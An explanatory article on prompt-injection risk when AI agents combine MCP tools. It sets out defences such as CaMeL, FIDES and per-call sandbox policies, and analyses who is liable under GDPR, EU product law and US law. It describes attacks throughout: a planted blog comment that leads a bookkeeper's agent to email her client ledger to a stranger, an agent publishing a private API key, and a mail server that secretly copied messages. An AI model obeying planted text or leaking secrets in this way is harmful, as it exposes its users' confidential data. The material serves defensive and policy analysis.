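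On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as office work and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This loss is modest, but it may be larger on work that doesn't resemble the benchmark. For example, an agent that must plan before reading a page has trouble with a request such as "follow the steps on the tax office's page".

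FIDES, a system from a Microsoft team described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025), also tracks origin and secrecy but lets the model plan as it goes. It can store a tool result under a variable name so that the planning model never reads the text. If the model needs a fact from the result, it can get an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, that is too short to carry an instruction. This allows some of the tasks that a simple tainted session would block, but not those where the agent must read the stranger's text freely and then act on it.

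Wang and colleagues mention a newer variant in which each value carries a list of permitted actions, and a combination of values keeps only the actions that appear on every list. A message containing the ledger could then never be shared more widely than the ledger itself.

These systems still depend on labels, and Adam and colleagues object that people must write the specifications for external tools by hand and keep them current. The host application's labels also can't control what happens inside a tool server. A mail sender like `postmark-mcp`, which copied every message to its developer, would receive only the messages the policy allowed, but it could still leak them.

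### A leaked key with no attacker

Adam and colleagues at Brown University describe a leak that involved no planted text and no hostile tool. A user asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an existing one, and later asks it to publish the whole new project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, which the agent publishes with everything else. The team observed this with Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Haiku.

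The user asked for both steps, and both tools worked as documented. Toxic flow analysis wouldn't report a data leak flow for these two tools because neither brings in untrusted content. The agent has only B (access to sensitive systems or private data) and C (the ability to change state or communicate externally), so the Rule of Two allows it to act without supervision. Meta excludes agent mistakes from the rule's scope. An approval prompt would show a request to publish the project, which is what the user wanted.

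Adam and colleagues argue that fixed, global rules can't prevent this kind of leak. Copying a configuration file is usually harmless, and so is publishing a project. In a second version of the case, the file contains only a debugging setting, and the user has good reason to publish it. A rule that blocks network access would stop both versions, and the team expects users would soon turn it off.

The argument is convincing for rules about tools, folders or network access, but weaker for rules that inspect content. A fixed rule against publishing anything that looks like an API key could distinguish the two versions of this case, but it would miss secrets without a recognizable format, such as a ledger or an unannounced price.

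The team instead proposes setting a new policy for each tool call. A program first analyzes a tool's code and summarizes its effects, such as writing files or using the network. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox that accepts instructions from the host application, and the analysis verifies that no effect occurs outside its sandbox. When the agent is about to publish the project, the host application can hide the configuration file from that tool call or deny the call network access.

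They compared this with simpler protections in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Besides the leaked key, the scenarios covered an agent that writes a file to the wrong folder and a tool that secretly reports usage data while a developer works on confidential code:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
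| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox policy for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Adam and colleagues call these results preliminary. They replayed recorded sessions, and their prototype took its policies from an assumed source that always supplied the right one. In the key scenario, they also made the agent aware of whether the file contained a secret. The test therefore shows that the system can enforce a good policy, but not who or what would recognize the key in practice. The team suggests that a language model could write the policies, but a mistake by that model could let the key through.

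Tool developers would also have to change their code. The prototype analyzes only tools written in Rust, and similar analysis is harder in Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers use. The prototype also controls web access by domain. Reading and publishing posts on a social network can involve the same domain, so a policy that lets the agent read posts may also let it publish them.

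## Who is responsible for the combined risk

After the leak, the bookkeeper's clients will want to know who should pay for it. That question is easy to confuse with who could have prevented the leak and who had promised to prevent it. The maker of the host application could have blocked the email to the stranger but may never have promised to. The bookkeeper may owe her clients compensation even though she had little chance of noticing that her agent had obeyed a comment on a blog. The stranger is the obvious culprit, but he is anonymous and probably can't pay, so the dispute will be among the people and companies the clients can find.

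### The user or company that chose the tools

The bookkeeper chose all three tools, gave them their permissions and knew what was in her files. Companies whose products were used in demonstrated attacks have made similar arguments. Cursor answered Zenity Labs' report on the Jira attack by recommending that users "review each MCP server before installation" and prefer servers that access trusted content. Anthropic told LayerX that the calendar attack "falls outside our current threat model", because users configure local servers and grant them permissions themselves. Its spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that people should be as careful with these servers as with any third-party software.

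Anthropic gave a similar answer about a problem that involves running commands rather than combining tools. The security company OX Security found that the code for starting a local tool server runs whatever command it receives, even if no server starts. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design decision, not a coding error. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic didn't consider the behavior a valid vulnerability because the user can approve or deny the file change that adds the command. Anthropic's later security policy made developers responsible for securing their code. OX Security's researchers replied that "developers are not security engineers" and can't all be expected to find the same flaw independently.

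But the bookkeeper did roughly what Cursor recommends, and reviewing her servers one by one couldn't have revealed the leak path. Sticking to trusted content is hard because, as Willison objects, attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. The comparison with ordinary software doesn't quite work either, because someone who installs a spreadsheet program and a mail program doesn't expect a comment on a website to make the mail program send out their spreadsheets.

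Her permission was also narrower than these answers suggest. She allowed the agent to read files and send email, but nobody asked her whether to let a stranger's text cause it to do both. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, whose three authors work for companies that sell security or compliance products, points out that engineers used to study two systems before connecting them, while MCP lets end users connect them without an engineer.

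A company with an administrator is easier to hold responsible. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* makes the customer "responsible for vetting and verifying the suitability" of the apps it builds or adds. Later changes to a custom server's tools take effect only after an administrator reviews them. OpenAI also expects administrators to monitor for prompt injection when they use Developer Mode, according to its *App Security Whitepaper*. An administrator who approves both a private knowledge base and a public support desk can see both lists of tools. She could reasonably be expected to consider them together, although OpenAI's instructions describe only a review of each server.

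The warnings don't always suit the people who read them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes full access to MCP tools as "powerful but dangerous" and meant for developers who know how to configure it safely. But users can now add a custom server without turning on that mode. They read a risk warning and tick a box for each server, though their account's policies may impose further limits. A user who has ticked the box for three servers has accepted a risk from each, but this is weak evidence that she understood the risk of using them together.

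### The host application

The maker of the host application can best prevent the leak, because the host has the list of tools and can stop a call. MCP also makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy.

Host makers also encourage people to combine tools. OpenAI suggests using a single prompt to retrieve internal data with one app and create a ticket from the result with another. Claude recommends connectors during a chat when they seem relevant, and Anthropic automatically makes every connector in its directory eligible to be recommended. If Claude had suggested the mail sender to a bookkeeper who already had the other two tools, Anthropic could hardly say that she alone chose the combination.

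But the security section of MCP's specification sets weaker requirements for hosts than for servers. Servers "MUST" validate inputs, control access, limit how often the agent can call them, and sanitize outputs. The measures on the host's side are marked "SHOULD". They include asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, showing her a tool's inputs to prevent data theft, checking results before the model reads them, and keeping a log.

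Sanitizing outputs is the only mandatory duty that comes close to addressing the planted comment, and it falls on the web reader's vendor. A web reader can strip program code from a page, but it cannot reliably identify which sentences an agent will treat as instructions. The measures most likely to stop the email are all recommendations to the host.

A draft of the specification's overview is more strictly worded, with the principle that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the page gives the word its binding technical meaning only in capitals. The page also says that MCP can't enforce its security principles, and that implementers "SHOULD" build consent into their products. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to these principles in the July version. A host that lets users click "always allow"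 could probably claim to follow them.

Even a host that ignored a "MUST" in a technical standard wouldn't owe the bookkeeper money for that reason alone, because the standard is not a law or a contract with her. A court might still use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

Host makers can't always know which files are confidential, and a host that blocked every agent with all three capabilities would be useless for much office work. These are reasonable objections to requiring host makers to prevent every leak, but much weaker objections to requiring them to warn users. The host already needs the list of tools to route calls, and checking it when the user adds a tool takes very little computing time. LayerX's Roy Paz wants a "shared responsibility" model that would make clear who secures each layer of an AI product. Under such a model, the host maker could be responsible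 for warning the user that adding the mail sender gives the agent all three capabilities, and the user for deciding whether to continue.

### Connector vendors

The mail sender's vendor could have limited messages to approved addresses by default, so that the bookkeeper would have had to turn the limit off herself before mail could go anywhere else. Anthropic requires connectors in fields such as finance and medicine to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. A tax-filing connector would presumably come under this rule, but a general mail sender might not.

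The vendor can reply that it sold a tool for sending email, and the tool sent the email. According to a draft posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, the host trusts the server to do only what it should, and the server trusts the host to send it vetted inputs. (The draft is an individual submission and doesn't represent the IETF's position.) In the bookkeeper's case, the tool deserved the host's trust. The host failed when it passed the tool an address and text that came from following a stranger's instructions.

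This reply is strong for an honest vendor that documented its tool accurately. It doesn't help a vendor like the developer of `postmark-mcp`, who copied customers' mail on purpose, or one whose tool is insecure by itself, for example because it accepts requests without checking who sent them.

Contracts can nevertheless put the cost on that vendor. Under the terms for listing software in Anthropic's directory, developers must indemnify Anthropic (cover its costs) for claims "arising from or related to your Software or users' interactions with it". If the bookkeeper used Claude with three connectors from the directory and a client sued Anthropic over the leak, Anthropic could argue that the claim was related to all three and ask each vendor to pay. The clause has no exception for harm that depends on another vendor's connector or on Claude's choice of tool calls. How far a court would enforce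 the clause depends on the facts and the governing law.

Such a clause can require one company to pay another after a claim, but it gives the bookkeeper's clients no new rights. Anthropic says standard listings don't involve a negotiated agreement, so a small vendor mostly has to accept the terms or stay out of the directory. Vendors in turn leave the checking to their customers. Boomi, which makes software for connecting business systems, for example, tells customers setting up its server in ChatGPT that they are responsible for verifying that the server is safe.

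### Directories and the protocol's designers

Users may assume that someone has checked a connector if it is listed in a directory. The official MCP registry requires only proof that the publisher owns the code repository or the domain, and *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* warns that this could give users a false sense of security. Anthropic reviews submissions to its own directory but says it doesn't require technical proof of domain ownership.

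Anthropic says in its directory policy that it reviews software for compatibility with "other Software", though the detailed rules mostly concern interference between tools. Its developer terms allow it to test listed software but don't oblige it to monitor any. According to ConductAtlas's record of Anthropic's privacy policy, supporting an integration doesn't mean endorsing it. OpenAI reviews the apps in its registry before making them available but leaves customers to verify that each one suits their organization.

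A directory could publish which of the three capabilities each connector provides, so that host applications can check combinations. The case for holding a directory responsible is therefore strongest when it knows a connector's capabilities but doesn't disclose them, or when it recommends a connector without considering those already installed.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* accepts reports about flaws in the specification or the official programming libraries, such as login bypasses, leaked tokens and coding errors. The bookkeeper's leak involves none of these. Although some critics blame the protocol, the project could accept the leak as a vulnerability only if it treated the freedom to combine tools as a flaw in the protocol. For local servers run with reduced privileges, the policy makes whoever deploys them responsible for isolating them.

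The July 2026 version of MCP moved more work out of the protocol. Before the release, Akamai, a company that sells security services, wrote that the change left it "entirely up to the developers" to build critical security boundaries, though it also credited the update with removing several older risks. In a post, the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, welcomed the protocol "narrowing its responsibilities" and leaving other concerns to systems that already handle them well. This is reasonable engineering as long as something does handle those concerns, and for the combined risk that would have to be the host.

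### European data protection law

Suppose the bookkeeper works in the European Union, and the leaked ledger belongs to a small firm and includes its staff's names and bank details. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects those details because they are about identifiable people. It wouldn't protect the firm's total sales. If those figures leaked, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the bookkeeper or on trade secret law.

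The GDPR distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles the data on a controller's behalf. If the firm hires the bookkeeper to run payroll on its instructions, the firm is probably the controller and she is its processor. If she decides why and how to use the data herself, she is a controller. In either role, Article 32 requires her to have security appropriate to the risk.

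As a processor, she also needs the firm's written authorization before she brings in another processor, and she remains fully liable to the firm if that processor fails in its duties. The companies behind the host application and the mail sender would probably count as further processors, because client data passes through their systems. The file reader's vendor wouldn't if its program runs only on her computer and sends nothing back. If a connector forwards data to a second AI service, as PromptArmor believes many do, that service may be another processor that the firm never authorized.

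Under Article 82, a person who suffers damage because somebody broke the regulation can claim compensation, including for distress. Processors have narrower liability than controllers, since they owe compensation only if they broke the regulation's specific rules for processors or acted against lawful instructions. When several parties are responsible for the same damage, each owes the victim the full amount and can then recover the others' shares from them.

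In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related case, in which hackers had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that the agency had to prove its security was adequate, though the theft alone didn't show that it wasn't. The hackers' crime didn't automatically excuse the agency. The court also held that a person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can count as damage.

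The bookkeeper would therefore have to justify giving one agent access to the web, the client files and an unrestricted mail sender, perhaps with approval prompts turned off. OpenAI and Anthropic warn customers to be careful about what they connect, so she would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. She could answer that the warnings concerned malicious servers and that none of hers were malicious. The Bulgarian case involved an ordinary break-in, and the ruling doesn't settle whether checking each tool separately is adequate security for the combination.

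The GDPR also requires controllers to build data protection into the systems they use, but only encourages software makers to design products that help them do so. The person or company that connected the tools is therefore the first to be held responsible under the regulation, even though the host maker may have been better able to stop the leak. Someone who connects tools purely for personal use is exempt, because the regulation doesn't cover household activities.

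### Why a leak alone isn't product damage in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products, without proof of negligence. It treats software as a product, whether installed or used over the internet. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so it doesn't cover the tools as the bookkeeper installed them. A later update that substantially changed one of the tools could bring it under the directive.

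Even then, her clients couldn't use the directive to claim for the leak itself. It compensates individuals, not firms, for death and injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. According to its introductory recitals, a leak is distinct from the destruction or corruption of data, and an infringement of privacy doesn't create liability by itself. The stranger copied the ledger but left the original intact. Even if he had got the agent to delete it, the bookkeeper couldn't have claimed for the data, because she used it for work. A client might be able to claim for a medically recognized psychological illness caused by the leak.

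The directive would be relevant if the example were slightly different. Suppose a man at home gives his agent a web reader and a tool that can delete files, and a planted comment gets the agent to delete his only copies of the family photographs. The directive covers this kind of damage, but he would need to show that a product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

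Several provisions on connected products would help the user against the maker of the host application. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. A host maker that advertises combining tools could hardly call a combination of two common ones unforeseeable. According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and a contract can't exclude that liability. A court may, however, reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault.

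It would be harder to hold the deletion tool's vendor liable. The directive makes a component's manufacturer liable if the component was defective and made the larger product defective, but a deletion tool that deletes the file it is told to delete may have no defect. The larger product's manufacturer must also have had control over the connection, for instance by consenting to it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making the connection technically possible or by recommending a brand. The recitals treat a component differently if the manufacturer presents it as part of its own product. A connector that Claude suggests in a chat seems to fall between these two cases, and a court would have to decide which it resembles more.

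The directive would not cover many community tool servers, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts will also have to decide whether an agent that follows planted text is defective. A manufacturer would point out that no one has found a complete fix for prompt injection. A claimant could reply that the manufacturer didn't need one, because it could have made the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything.

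### Duties before anything goes wrong

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products. Most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks of a product's foreseeable use, limit the ways to attack it, and take care that components they integrate from other suppliers don't compromise its security. If the bookkeeper adds a server herself, the host maker can argue that the last duty doesn't apply because it didn't integrate the server.

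This argument wouldn't excuse the company from covering added servers in its risk assessment, since adding them is an obvious use of a program that has a button for it. The act also defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A regulator could conclude that a host application has such a susceptibility even though its code contains no bug, and the company's own threat model wouldn't settle the question. Cloud services are a harder case because the act covers remote processing that a product needs to work and that its manufacturer is responsible for. That may exclude a connector that another company runs on its own servers.

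Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply with the act. The rule applies only to high-risk systems. The act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not bookkeeping. The recruiter whose agent scored CVs in David C's example could therefore be using a high-risk system, and a vendor that supplied one of its tools could need such an agreement with the system's provider. The main duties for the listed uses start in December 2027.

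Article 25 requires an agreement between the provider and its suppliers, but exempts tools that are public under a free and open-source license, which would cover many MCP servers. Two suppliers of the same agent don't have to tell each other anything, but the provider would have the information to examine their tools together if it asked the right questions. Under Article 25, the person who combined the tools can also become the provider. For example, a company that changes a general-purpose agent's intended purpose to screening applicants takes on the provider's duties.

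### Negligence and enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The bookkeeper's clients would probably rely on their contract with her, on state law, or on a negligence claim, which requires proof that she failed to take reasonable care and caused them harm. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed one in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), after thieves took employees' data from a medical center's computers, and held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on an internet-accessible system must use reasonable care to protect it. The principle could extend to a company that gives an agent access to its payroll, though courts in other states may disagree.

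An honest connector vendor has some protection under American product law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary that many courts follow, the seller of a sound component is liable only if the seller took a substantial part in integrating it into a product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. The mail sender's vendor took no part in combining it with the other tools. Product law also mainly covers injury and property damage, so a claim over a leak alone would face much the same obstacle as in Europe.

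The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015, a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to pursue the hotel group Wyndham over weak security that hackers had exploited, and rejected the argument that the hackers' crime put the matter outside the FTC's power.

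Applying this test to a host application raises the dispute between Cursor and Willison again. The host maker has a good defense if a user can avoid the harm by choosing her servers carefully, but not if even careful people can't recognize a dangerous combination. The bookkeeper's clients are in a better position on this point than she is, because they chose none of the tools and may not have known that she used an agent. A deception case would depend on what the company had promised, and Anthropic's notice that verification "isn't a security audit" would make one harder to bring.

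### Proving what the agent did

Anyone who brings one of these claims has to show how the ledger reached the stranger. The mail vendor's log wouldn't show whether the bookkeeper or a comment had prompted the email. The host application's record of the conversation could show this, but MCP only recommends that hosts keep a log. The July 2026 version of MCP documents a common way to attach tracing identifiers to requests, which could help an investigator match the host's records with each vendor's.

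Access to such records depends on the type of account. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers retrieve their users' conversations, including those that used apps, through a compliance service. A bookkeeper with a smaller account would have to rely on her own chat history and whatever the companies agreed to give her. The agent told her only the tax deadline, and she can't report the leak until she finds it. The GDPR normally gives a controller 72 hours to notify the authorities after becoming aware of a breach.
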